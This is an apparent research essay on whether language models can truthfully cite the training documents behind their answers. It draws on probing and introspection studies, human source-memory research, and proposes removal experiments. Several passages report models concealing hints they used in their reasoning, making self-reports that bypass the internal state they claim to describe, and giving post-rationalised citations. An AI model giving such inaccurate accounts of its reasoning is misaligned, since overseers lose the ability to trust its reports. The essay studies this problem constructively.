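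A short question gives a model much less information. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that putting metadata before the training text made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short extract.

### When the model learned the fact

The best evidence that a model retains something about its own training concerns the order in which it learned facts. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each on facts about different famous people. They replaced the names with random strings so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. After the last stage, they asked about these people in wording that the training data hadn't used, and averaged the model's activations separately for the people from each stage. Along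 one direction in activation space, the six averages lined up in exactly the order of training.

A linear probe, which classifies by a weighted sum of the model's activations, distinguished people the model had learned about in stage 1 of training from those in stage 6 with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers tested it only on people they had left out of the probe's training data. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when they shuffled the probe's labels, used a model without the staged training, or mixed the six sets of facts from the start. Controlling for the size of the activations, the model's confidence and similar statistics weakened the signal in some cases but didn't remove it.

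This signal indicates only roughly when a model was trained on a fact. Probes did worse on neighbouring stages, and 30 more passes through all the data, mixed together, reduced accuracy on stages 1 and 6 to about 63%. The signal also doesn't reliably show when the model first learned something. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained again on an earlier stage's facts, that stage moved to the recent end of the line. If a model trained on the four bridge pages at different times, the signal would probably reflect the last page most strongly, regardless of which page the model learned the year from.

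One of their tests comes closer to measuring whether the weights record which document taught a fact. They included every person in both training stages but used different questions in each, so the probe had to detect when the model had trained on a particular question. It was right only about 60% of the time, and the signal disappeared after mixed training.

Ordinary pretraining leaves a weaker trace of when a model was trained on a text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that open models gave slightly higher probabilities to samples from later in their training. A similar model trained on the data in a different order showed almost no correlation with the original order. For one model, the researchers could still detect the order of its first pass through the data after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training.

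The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, time accounts for only about 1% of the variation, since 0.1² is 0.01. The strength of the evidence grows with the number of examples:

z ≈ correlation × √(number of examples)

A z above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. With a correlation of 0.01, a million examples give a z of 10, but a hundred give only 0.1. Kuditipudi and colleagues can therefore show that someone has built one model from another, but they can't use this method to find out when in training a model saw a particular sentence. Even if we knew for certain in which half of training the model learned a fact, about 182 million of Chang and colleagues' passages would remain candidates for its source.

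### Telling memory from the prompt

Activations are more informative about whether an answer came from memory at all. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) first tested whether a model could supply a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. They deleted the name from the passage if the model could, so that it had to complete a sentence from memory, and left the name in if it couldn't, so that it had to take the name from the passage. They then tested whether a probe could distinguish the two cases from the model's activations.

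For three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, a linear probe scored between 0.935 and 0.958, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only the passages' text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording revealed some of the answers but not most.

The probe detected more than whether the prompt contained a passage. When Brink and colleagues paired questions that a model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the probe classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. Its accuracy fell to 72% when an unrelated passage happened to contain the words of the answer. When the model knew the answer and also had a passage that stated it, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues take these classifications to show which source the models used, but they had no independent record of the source, so the figure may partly reflect the probe's bias.

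This probe could show someone checking a citation that a model gave "1911" from memory despite having a relevant page in its prompt, but not which of the four pages the model had learned the year from.

### Readable by a probe, used by the model

A model may contain information about where it learned a fact even if no probe finds it. If a probe does find it, the model may still not use that information when it cites a source, so a successful probe is not evidence that the model's self-citations are truthful.

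Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured the gap between what a probe can read and what a model reports. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations at one of them, and asked it which one. Early in pretraining, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. By the end of training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. When they disturbed a later layer instead, the fully trained model answered correctly only 37.7% of the time.

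The probe reached 37.2% accuracy even on a network with random, untrained weights, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. A probe's success therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to record anything.

A readable signal can also point to the wrong source. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes an attention head (a component that draws information from earlier tokens) whose attention usually shows which part of a document an answer came from. When the model answered from memory instead, the head still attended to the answer in the document, so using it to identify the source would have wrongly credited the document.

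Models can learn to report some information about where they learned a fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model trained in two stages and trained it further to identify which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names they had held back from this extra training. They don't claim that models use this information in ordinary answers.

An accurate report may not rely on the signal it seems to describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report the activation of one of their own neurons at a given word. After ordinary training on the correct values, the reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value while the model was running. For neurons in later layers, the reports were mostly unrelated to the new values, so the model must have been estimating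 the original values from other information correlated with them. The researchers call this causal bypass.

The same could be true of the 79.8%. The model may have used the training-order signal, or something else that differed between the two stages. An experimenter could test this by shifting the activations for a stage 1 name along the training-order direction and checking whether the model's report changes to stage 2.

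### Evidence on introspection

Under the modest standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), introspection requires a relevant causal connection between a model's internal state and what the model reports about it. Models can sometimes meet that standard. The experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inject the activation pattern for a concept into a model and then ask the model about its internal state. One model described an injected pattern for capital letters as an "overly intense, high-volume concept", according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In a hundred control trials without a real injection, the production models never reported one.

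*Latent Introspection* (2026) used a stricter control. The experimenters injected the concept during the first turn of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it, so the transcript was identical with and without the injection. With some prompts, the model's responses still contained information about which concept they had injected. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), changing particular internal components changed whether a model reported a disturbance and where it said the disturbance was.

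Sceptics think these models may only be detecting that something is unusual. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input. *Latent Introspection* offers a milder explanation. Changing the input also changes the activations, so the models may have access to the state but be confused about the source. This does little to support self-citation, which requires the model to identify the source correctly.

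Models also make mistakes about sources within a single conversation. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six models go through a list of word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked later who had supplied each word, with the conversation still in context, the models were right for 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own. Without feedback on their answers, they were right for only 38% of their own words, which they tended to credit to the user.

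In other cases, a model's explanation of its answer omits what influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models used hints planted in the prompt but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. It also reports that models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

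A model's citations can similarly change with little effect on its answers. Van Dort and Heuss told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never to cite information it hadn't taken from the document. They then amplified by 20% the components that promote citation, which restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. They also weakened components that citation depends on, which removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations with a small loss of accuracy. Citing and answering aren't fully separate, since a citation also depended on the model's state at the answer. But if a developer can add or remove a citation without changing the answer, the citation is weak evidence of how the model produced the answer.

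Nearly all of this evidence concerns events in the current prompt or conversation. Introspection could make a self-citation more truthful only if a trace of the training event reappeared in the activations when the model answered, and the report would be no more accurate than that trace. For example, a model that accurately reported the training-order signal would give the wrong date for a fact it learned early in training if the fact appeared again later.

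### Training a model to cite from a trace

Tang and colleagues largely cured causal bypass by making it costly. During training, they sometimes replaced the neuron's value with a random one and required the model to report the replacement:

loss = w × error on natural values + (1 − w) × error on replaced values + β × drift

The number w balances the two kinds of error. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions. After this training, reports followed the replaced values much more closely and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers that the training hadn't covered.

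This method could work for citations only if documents stating the same fact left different traces. The signals described above can distinguish memory from the prompt, one kind of source from another, or an earlier period from a later one, but not page B from pages A, C and D. Unusual wording might identify page B, but it would be evidence of where the model learned the wording, not where it learned the year.

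The developer would also need correct answers to train on. Tang and colleagues could read a neuron's value directly, but a developer knows the origin of a fact only after controlling the corpus or retraining the model without the document. The training examples would therefore mostly be invented facts that appear in one place. A model could learn to cite these correctly and still infer the sources of ordinary facts from the subject of the question, much as Tang and colleagues' models failed on neurons they hadn't been trained on.

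Finally, the citation would have to depend on the trace. It should change to match if an experimenter alters only the trace, and stay the same if the experimenter only rewords the question. High accuracy on held-out questions can't replace this test, because a model could achieve that accuracy just by matching labels to subjects.

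## Human errors about the source of a memory

People often know something without knowing where they learned it, and they sometimes confidently name the wrong source. Psychologists can study these mistakes in a laboratory because they control who tells a participant what, and can compare the true source with the one the participant later names.

### Judging a source without a tag

Source monitoring is the process of judging where a memory came from. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the main theory of it in 1993. According to Johnson and Mitchell, in *Source Monitoring*, a memory usually has no label that identifies its source, so people infer the source from the memory's qualities. Memories of things seen tend to include more visual detail and a clearer time and place, while memories of things imagined tend to include more of the thinking that produced them. Some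 dreams, however, are more vivid than some waking events.

Most source judgments are quick, but people can also check them. Someone may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that week. People are more likely to check when a mistake would have serious consequences.

People fill gaps in memory with what they expect. In a 1981 experiment that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people waited briefly in an office and later tended to forget a skull that was in the room and to remember books, though there were none. In another experiment, people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher and often remembered hearing that he had broken it, mistaking their own inference for something they had heard.

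Johnson and Mitchell stress that correct and mistaken judgments about a memory's source come from the same process. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that someone clearly remembers the occasion. Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel, in *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, asked people after each source judgment whether they remembered the event or only knew that it had happened. Many of the correct judgments came with "know" responses, which means that partial, vague information can be enough to get the source right.

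### Taking another person's idea for one's own

In cryptomnesia, people mistake someone else's idea for their own. The Wall Street Journal cites George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" as a possible case because it shares a melody with a hit from 1963.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied cryptomnesia in the laboratory in 1989. Groups of four people took turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Each person then tried to recall only their own answers and to think of new ones that nobody had given. According to an account quoted by The Marginalian (2014), 75% of participants recalled at least one of another person's answers as their own, and 70% repeated at least one old answer as new. Preston and Wegner, in *The Eureka Error*, put the rate at about 3% to 9%.

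The higher figures are percentages of people who gave at least one answer that was someone else's, and the lower ones are percentages of all answers, so they don't contradict each other. If a person gives 16 answers and each has a 7% chance of being someone else's, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%.

How often people plagiarize unintentionally also depends on the task and its conditions. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) reports substantially more plagiarism when people took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles. In three studies, *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* found that perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting where people recalled the answers affected the rate.

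Whether people mistake someone else's idea for their own can depend more on what they do with it afterward than on how they first heard it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had groups of four students suggest unusual uses for objects such as a brick. Each student then wrote improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others and did nothing with the rest. A week later, the students tried to recall the ideas they had originally suggested. On average, they claimed 0.26 of every 12 ideas from other people that they had left alone, and about 1.4 of every 12 that they had improved. In a second experiment, with ideas about university and city life, the figure rose from 0.62 to 1.59. Picturing an idea had no significant effect on these mistakes.

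Perfect and Stark's explanation is that improving an idea takes the same kind of thinking as having one, so the memory of the improved idea has the qualities people expect of their own ideas.

Preston and Wegner found that a feeling of effort unrelated to a puzzle can mislead people about who solved it. They told 26 women that they were taking turns with a partner to solve anagrams, and had them squeeze a handgrip at certain moments. Later, the women claimed to have solved 10.5% of the partner's anagrams when they had squeezed while the puzzle was on screen and relaxed when the solution appeared. With other patterns of squeezing, they claimed 2.8% to 6.2%. Squeezing and then relaxing resembles the effort and relief of solving a puzzle.

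### Remembering a fact without the occasion

In source amnesia, a person remembers a fact but nothing about the occasion when they learned it. Clinicians had noticed this in some patients with memory disorders, and Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, designed an experiment to study it. One of two experimenters read aloud each of a series of made-up statements about people, some of whom were well known. After various delays, the researchers tested memory for the statements and their sources.

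The statements were fictional so that participants couldn't have learned them elsewhere. Experimenters invent facts for language models for the same reason. The design can also distinguish participants who recall a statement but name the wrong experimenter from those who forget learning it in the experiment at all and think it came from a newspaper.

Older adults also have trouble remembering sources. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) raise the possibility that ageing affects memory for sources more than memory for facts.

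Johnson and Mitchell describe two stages at which source memory can fail. The hippocampus binds the features of an event together, and disrupting this process leaves less evidence about the source. Frontal regions of the brain later help evaluate that evidence, and damage there can produce false memories that a person sincerely believes.

### Misremembering what came from a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether people remember which of their work they did with AI. 184 people thought of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had a chatbot's help with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, they looked at their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea and the sentence were theirs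 alone or made with the chatbot.

People had the most trouble naming an idea's source when they had used the chatbot for either the idea or the sentence, but not both. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower when the chatbot had supplied only the idea and 86% lower when it had supplied only the sentence. The effect on accuracy depends on the starting point. If people were right 95% of the time about work done alone (an invented figure), their odds would be 19 to 1. A 95% fall would leave odds of 0.95 to 1, or about 49% accuracy, and an 86% fall would leave about 73% accuracy. When people had used the chatbot for both steps, the odds fell less.

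Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. The mixed results suggest that people judged where an idea came from partly by who had worded it. Similarly, a reader might remember the year for the Ellerholt Bridge as coming from the page with the most memorable wording.

### Plausible causes that nobody observed

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe what caused their own behaviour, and name a plausible cause instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it.

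Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that relates more closely to how people identify the source of an idea. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within a minute. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had helped them.

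According to Nisbett and Wilson, outsiders who know only the situation tend to give the same explanations as the people in it. Self-citation can be tested with a similar control. If a program that was never trained on the documents can guess a model's sources as accurately as the model can name them, the citations are not evidence that the model has special access to its past. The classifier that beat DebugLM's tags served as this control. Huang and colleagues' model did much better than a program that matched titles to questions, so it had learned something an outsider would lack. But it may have learned which document contains a fact rather than which document taught it that fact.

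### The painter and the accident

In the 1966 paper "Remembering", the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher asked what has to be true for someone to remember an event. In one of their cases, a painter sets out to paint an imaginary farmyard. His parents recognise it as a scene he saw once as a child, accurate down to the people and their clothes. He believes he made it up, but Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering it.

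Álvarez's *Remembering and relearning* discusses another case from Martin and Deutscher. Kent is in an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident then destroys Kent's memory of that whole period, so Gray tells him the details of the first. Kent later forgets this conversation but retains the details, and now seems to remember the first accident. Martin and Deutscher think he clearly does not remember it.

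| Person | What they know | What produced the knowledge | Where they think it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painter | How a farmyard looked | Seeing it once as a child | His imagination |
| Kent | Details of his first accident | Gray's account, based on Kent's own | Seeing the accident |
| A participant in Brown and Murphy's experiment | A musical instrument | Another person's answer | Their own thinking |

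Kent's case is the most useful for understanding self-citation because the source he would name is real and relevant. He was at the accident, and it looked as he says it did. What he saw is even an indirect cause of what he knows, since Gray could not have described the accident without it. But if Gray had changed the colour of a car, Kent would now "remember" the wrong colour. Similarly, a model that cites Hollis for a year it learned from later historians would give the wrong year if those historians had changed it.

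The second accident works like retraining without a document. It removed what Kent had kept from his own experience but left Gray's knowledge intact, and Kent then knew nothing about the first accident until Gray told him. His present knowledge therefore came through Gray. A different test is whether Kent would know the details if the first accident had never happened, and by that test the accident is a cause. Similarly, leaving Hollis's article out of the training data isn't the same as supposing that Hollis never wrote it.

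The painter makes the opposite mistake. He names no source, but his knowledge has one that others can identify from details he could hardly have invented. Likewise, if a model offers no citation, or describes a sentence as its own, the sentence may still have had a particular source in the training data.

Supporters of the classical causal theory of memory exclude cases like Kent's by requiring that the past experience leave a trace in the person and that this same trace help to produce the later memory. Álvarez argues that newer theories make it harder to separate remembering from relearning. Some philosophers think that traces are distributed and "promiscuous", so that what a person keeps from one experience mixes with what they keep from others. If so, Álvarez argues, only intuition supports the rule that relearning can never be remembering.

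A model's weights look much more like these mixed traces than like separate records, so it's hard to say when a model "remembers" a particular page. We can still ask the practical question of whose mistakes the model would repeat.

### How far the comparison with models holds

Like people, language models have no reliable tag showing where their knowledge came from. They have to base a citation on other clues, and the strongest is often the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues' model cited the article "Copenhagen" for a basketball date that wasn't in it. The model made this mistake about an article where one would expect to find the date, much as people mistakenly remember seeing books in an office that had none.

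People and language models can also get a fact right without identifying its source. TinyLlama answered most questions correctly but cited poorly when each document had its label only at the end. "Source amnesia" is too strong a term for this, because the model could often produce the label after reciting the rest of the document. Students claimed ideas as their own after improving them, and models similarly learned to cite scientific papers for answers they could mostly give before training on the labeled papers. These cases are alike only in their outcome, because the students seem to have mistaken one memory of thinking for another, while training made a title more probable after certain text.

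Models may have much less evidence about where they learned something than people usually have about events of the past week, which makes the comparison with human memory weaker. People store events with a place, a time and perhaps a voice, and source monitoring relies mainly on such details. A model's training text includes no place or speaker unless the text mentions them. The order of training leaves some signal in the activations, but the signal is coarse, and later exposure to the same fact can overwrite it.

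Most human knowledge differs from a memory of last week, though. Álvarez contrasts remembering an event with recalling that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Few adults could say where they learned that, and most would probably answer that they just know it. Johnson and Mitchell likewise say that people may attribute a thought to general knowledge when it lacks details of time and place. For a fact that appears in hundreds of documents, "general knowledge" is a better answer than any single title.

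People can also check a first impression against other memories, as with Frank and the party. A model can do something similar by reciting a document before giving its label, which improved citations in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments. But the model may recite a page that states the same fact and isn't where the model learned it.

The experiments on people give reason to expect mistakes in self-citation, but they don't show how common those mistakes are in language models. Brown and Murphy's participants confused their own contributions with those of three other people, whereas a model can cite the wrong one of perhaps millions of documents. Fabricated references, which name documents that don't exist, have no close counterpart in the participants' task.

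### Testing models on who supplied a word

Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. In July 2026, Ranjan and colleagues reported testing it in six open models with word pairs from an earlier study of people. The models had to copy each word that the user supplied and make up the others.

When asked about the source immediately after each pair, every model correctly identified all of its own words. Accuracy on the user's words ranged from 100% for some models down to 47.9% for Gemma 3 12B in one version of the test. Many of these errors began when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the user's, which made it unclear whose word the question was about. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to the models being able to look up the word, which was still in view.

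In the second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before being asked about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the user's words, twice the rate for their own. Ranjan and colleagues see this as consistent with the source-monitoring framework, in which perceived items carry richer detail. A habit of answering "the user" would produce the same pattern, since a model that always gave this answer would score 100% on the user's words and 0% on its own. One version of Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs.

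Ranjan and colleagues also calculated d′, which measures how well a model tells the two sources apart after removing its bias. A score of zero means the model can't tell them apart. Without feedback, most models scored close to zero, so their better results on the user's words came mainly from bias. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, scoring 2.01 on the shorter test and 1.62 on the longer one. An unbiased model with those scores would be right about 84% and 79% of the time.

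Telling the models after each answer whether they were right helped less than one might expect. Average accuracy became about 57% for both kinds of word. Gemma 3 12B began to systematically give the wrong source. Llama 3.3 70B became slightly more accurate on the shorter test, but also became more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Across the experiment, the models' confidence did not predict whether their answers were correct. People in similar tests score well above chance but far from perfectly, and they too tend to mistake imagined words for perceived ones.

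The six models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Ranjan and colleagues also left the context length, which limits how much of a conversation a model can process at once, at the software's default. If that was too short for the longer conversations, the models may have had no access to some early pairs.

As long as the conversation fits in the context window, the model can answer questions about it using the transcript, which records who wrote each word. The model has no similar record of its training documents. The conversation also leaves the weights unchanged, so a correct answer about it doesn't show whether training left a usable trace of a source. Llama 3.3 70B could be good at telling its own words from a user's and still be unable to identify the page from which it learned the year a bridge opened.

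A model that fails to cite correctly in a conversation could still learn to do so. TinyLlama is less than a tenth the size of the smallest model in these tests, yet it learned to give the right label for almost half of its correct answers.

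## Comparing self-citations with influence and retraining on the same facts

An experimenter could collect a model's self-citations and measure how much its answers depended on the cited documents. This would show how often a correct self-citation names a document from which the model learned the fact. No published study appears to have compared a model's self-citations with influence scores or retraining results for the same model.

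Researchers have studied the parts of this comparison separately. Huang and colleagues trained models to cite, but didn't test whether a model still gave the same answer after being retrained without the document it had cited. Other researchers have checked influence scores by retraining models that don't cite. *DATE-LM* (2025) used training data with planted errors, such as the claim that an Italian cheese came from Canada. For each method, the experimenters removed the ten examples it ranked highest for each entity, then retrained the model. On average over five runs, the retrained models repeated the errors less often when influence methods had chosen the examples than when simpler methods had.

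Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, using a small model trained on old books. They retrained it without the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each attribution method ranked highest for a sentence the model had written. The loss on that sentence was higher when their own method had chosen the passages than when the three other methods had, but they tested only four sentences.

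### Tracing stated confidence to training text

The closest study of a self-report examines a model's stated confidence in its answer. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had models answer questions and then give the probability that each answer was correct. For each question, they used word matching to find ten training texts that resembled the question and answer (content texts) and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply (confidence texts).

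They scored each text by gradient similarity, without a curvature correction, and compared every content text with every confidence text, which makes 100 pairs per question. Their measure is a ratio:

ratio = pairs in which the content text scores higher / pairs in which the confidence text scores higher

The study tested eleven versions of four open models from the OLMo and Llama families on 4,817 questions. The table gives the results for the final versions of the three OLMo models, with each ratio converted to the share of pairs in which the content text scored higher.

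| Model | Ratio | Content text higher | Ratio with the stated probability left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may imitate the language of certainty instead of basing its confidence on relevant content. In one case, OLMo-7B had to name the genre of *Foxy Brown*, and the training text that most influenced its reply was about confidence, not the question.

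The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. The shares are all close to half, and only one of the models has 13 billion weights, so the comparison can't show much about the effect of size. The small changes in the last column are a bigger problem. Xia and colleagues take them as a sign that their method is robust, but if leaving out the stated probability hardly changes the result, the scores may mostly reflect the question, the answer and the wording of the request. They also didn't retrain any model without the texts that scored highest. A model has to learn how to state a probability from some text, so some influence from confidence texts is not a fault.

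Still, the study raises the possibility that models learn the form of other self-reports from one set of texts, while the facts that would make those reports true are in another. The texts that teach the form of a self-citation include bibliographies and labeled documents. An experimenter could repeat the comparison for citations by computing the query gradient from the citation alone, then comparing the influence of documents that state the fact with that of texts that only list the title. The result would show how the model learned to write the citation, but not whether the citation names the origin of the fact.

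*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar pattern in what models say about their own behaviour. A model's self-description predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as the model's own, which suggests that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text. Training can improve such reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained models to describe behaviours they had learned, but those descriptions do not identify which documents the behaviours were learned from.

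### Checking a model's claims against removal

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares self-citations with influence for information in the prompt. The researchers gave models a question with a suggested answer and told them to end with a line stating what they had relied on. They then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four new attempts. They counted it as non-influential if the model still gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or hadn't followed the suggestion in the first place.

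A model that credits every suggestion would catch all the influential ones, so Zhou and colleagues scored both kinds of case:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the suggestions that influenced its answers, but also 65% of those that didn't, for a score of 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50. GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the eleven frontier models, 0.66, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others. The other nine models rarely mentioned a suggestion even when it had changed their answer.

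Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own answers, rewriting only the final line to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. A control model trained on shuffled lines stayed at chance, so the gain came from the removal results, not from practice with the format. The trained Qwen3-8B still got about one in six cases wrong, mostly by crediting information that agreed with its answer but hadn't changed it.

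That mistake is the in-prompt version of a post-rationalised citation. There is also some evidence that a model's reports about the prompt share a cause with the answers they describe. Afendulev and colleagues found a change to a model's cached values that reversed its report of where an answer came from. Making the same change while the model was answering sometimes altered which source supplied the answer, though the effect was weaker. Nobody has shown a similar link for training documents.

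### The matched-removal test

A comparable test for self-citation needs documents that all state the same fact, so that the model can't choose between them by which one agrees with its answer.

1. Invent several hundred facts and state each one in two documents with different labels. Match the two documents for length, clarity and number of copies.
2. Continue pretraining a model on these documents, mixed with ordinary text. Then teach the model to cite, using other facts.
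3. Ask about the invented facts and keep those that the model answers correctly while citing one of the two documents. The other document is the matched one.
4. Go back to the starting checkpoint and repeat the training without the cited document for each fact. Do the same without the matched document, and again without a random document that states neither this fact nor any other in the test.

One training run can remove a document for every fact at once, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of facts. The measure is:

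matched difference = drop in correct answers without the cited documents − drop without the matched documents

Both drops are measured from the same model's accuracy, which cancels out, so the matched difference is the accuracy without the matched documents minus the accuracy without the cited ones.

Suppose a model correctly answers questions about 500 invented facts and cites a supporting document for 300 of them, so 60% of its citations are correct. The table gives hypothetical results for two imaginary models on these 300 facts. A fifth set of results comes from removing both supporting documents.

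| Removed for each fact | Correct answers, citations unrelated to origin | Correct answers, citations that follow origin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 (100%) | 300 (100%) |
| Random document | 270 (90%) | 270 (90%) |
| Matched document | 213 (71%) | 246 (82%) |
| Cited document | 210 (70%) | 150 (50%) |
| Both supporting documents | 30 (10%) | 30 (10%) |

In the middle column, the drops are 30 and 29 points, a matched difference of 1 point. In the last column, they are 50 and 18 points, a difference of 32. A scorer who only checked whether the cited documents supported the answers would give both models 60%.

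With 300 facts, the standard error of the matched difference is about 4 points if the model loses each fact independently. One set of runs could therefore easily distinguish a 32-point difference from zero, but a 1-point difference would be well within the noise.

In the middle column, removing the cited documents caused a drop 20 points larger than removing random documents did, so the cited documents were part of the causal origin of some facts. But removing the matched documents caused an equally large drop. A search program that picked at random between the two supporting documents would therefore have named a cause as often as the model did.

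A matched difference near zero could also mean that both documents contributed equally to every fact, so there was no more important one to cite. The experimenter can prevent this by adding unlabeled copies of one randomly chosen document in each pair. Removing all copies of that document should then reduce the number of correct answers more than removing its partner. If it does, and the model still cites the two equally often, the citations don't reflect how much each document contributed.

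Much of the material for this test already exists. Li and colleagues built a corpus from invented encyclopedia articles, with five questions per article and paraphrases that keep the facts. The corpus also includes what they call anti-documents, which keep an article's topic, names and style but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions.

### The label-swap test

A large matched difference wouldn't prove that self-citations reveal where the model's knowledge came from, because a clearly written document might teach a model both its fact and its label unusually well. The model would then tend to cite the documents that influenced it most even if it chose labels only by subject. To rule this out, the experimenter has to separate the document that teaches the fact from the document whose label the model learns.

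Suppose document A states the opening year of an invented bridge and has no label, while document B, about the same bridge, is labeled. The model learns the year from A, and later training teaches it B's label. If the model then cites B for the year, the experimenter retrains it once without A and once without B to see which removal leaves it unable to give the year.

B must state the year, or the citation would fail an ordinary check for support. But B mustn't teach the model the year by itself. Labels seem harder to learn than facts, as they were for TinyLlama, so enough labeled copies to teach B's label would probably teach the year as well. One solution is to state the year in only one of B's labeled copies.

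The test also needs facts that B really did teach. For each fact, a coin flip decides which document the model trains on first.

| | Facts taught by A | Facts taught by B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 30 unlabeled copies of A | 30 unlabeled copies of B |
| Second stage | 10 labeled copies of B, one with the year | 10 labeled copies of B, one with the year |
| Removal that should erase the year | A | B |
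| Citation under the label hypothesis | B | B |
| Citation under the origin hypothesis | "No source known" | B |

The second stage is the same for the facts taught by A and those taught by B, so a model that matches labels to subjects should cite B about equally often for each group, perhaps for 66% of the first and 68% of the second. If the model's citations follow the origin, the figures might be 12% and 68%. In the final training stage, the experimenter should teach the model to say "no source known" using facts from both groups that are kept out of the test. Otherwise, a model might cite B only because it never learned to decline.

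A gap could also appear because the 30 earlier copies of B made its label easier to learn. The experimenter can check this by showing the model B's full text and asking for the label. If the model is equally accurate in both groups, easier learning of the label doesn't explain the gap. The gap might instead arise because the model has stored the fact in B's wording, which leads it to produce B's label. The citation would then be evidence of the fact's origin, though only for documents with distinctive wording.

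### What could distort the results

Removing a cited document also removes its label, so a test of the document's influence should measure changes in the answer, not in the citations. *ProvenAI* (2026) shows how easily the two kinds of change can be confused. In its worked example, a model correctly answered that two film directors had the same nationality and cited exactly the retrieved documents that supported this. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed either the answer or the set of citations. If removing one of those seven changed only the citations, that document wasn't a cause of the answer.

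An experimenter could also keep the label in the training data by replacing the cited document with an anti-document. The replacement should omit the fact rather than change it, because a false year would teach the model a competing answer.

In the invented results above, removing random documents unrelated to the facts lowered the score by 10 points. Yu and colleagues saw the same kind of loss when they retrained with new seeds and removed nothing. This loss should affect the cited and matched removals equally, so it should cancel out when the two are compared.

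Because some noise remains, the experiment should use several seeds, as *Small edits, large models* (2026) did to estimate the effect of removing single documents. For each seed, the experimenter should train a full model, collect that model's own citations and remove the documents it cited. It also helps to choose only facts that the model already answered correctly halfway through training, as Yu and colleagues did in their retraining experiment. This excludes facts the model happened to get right only at the end.

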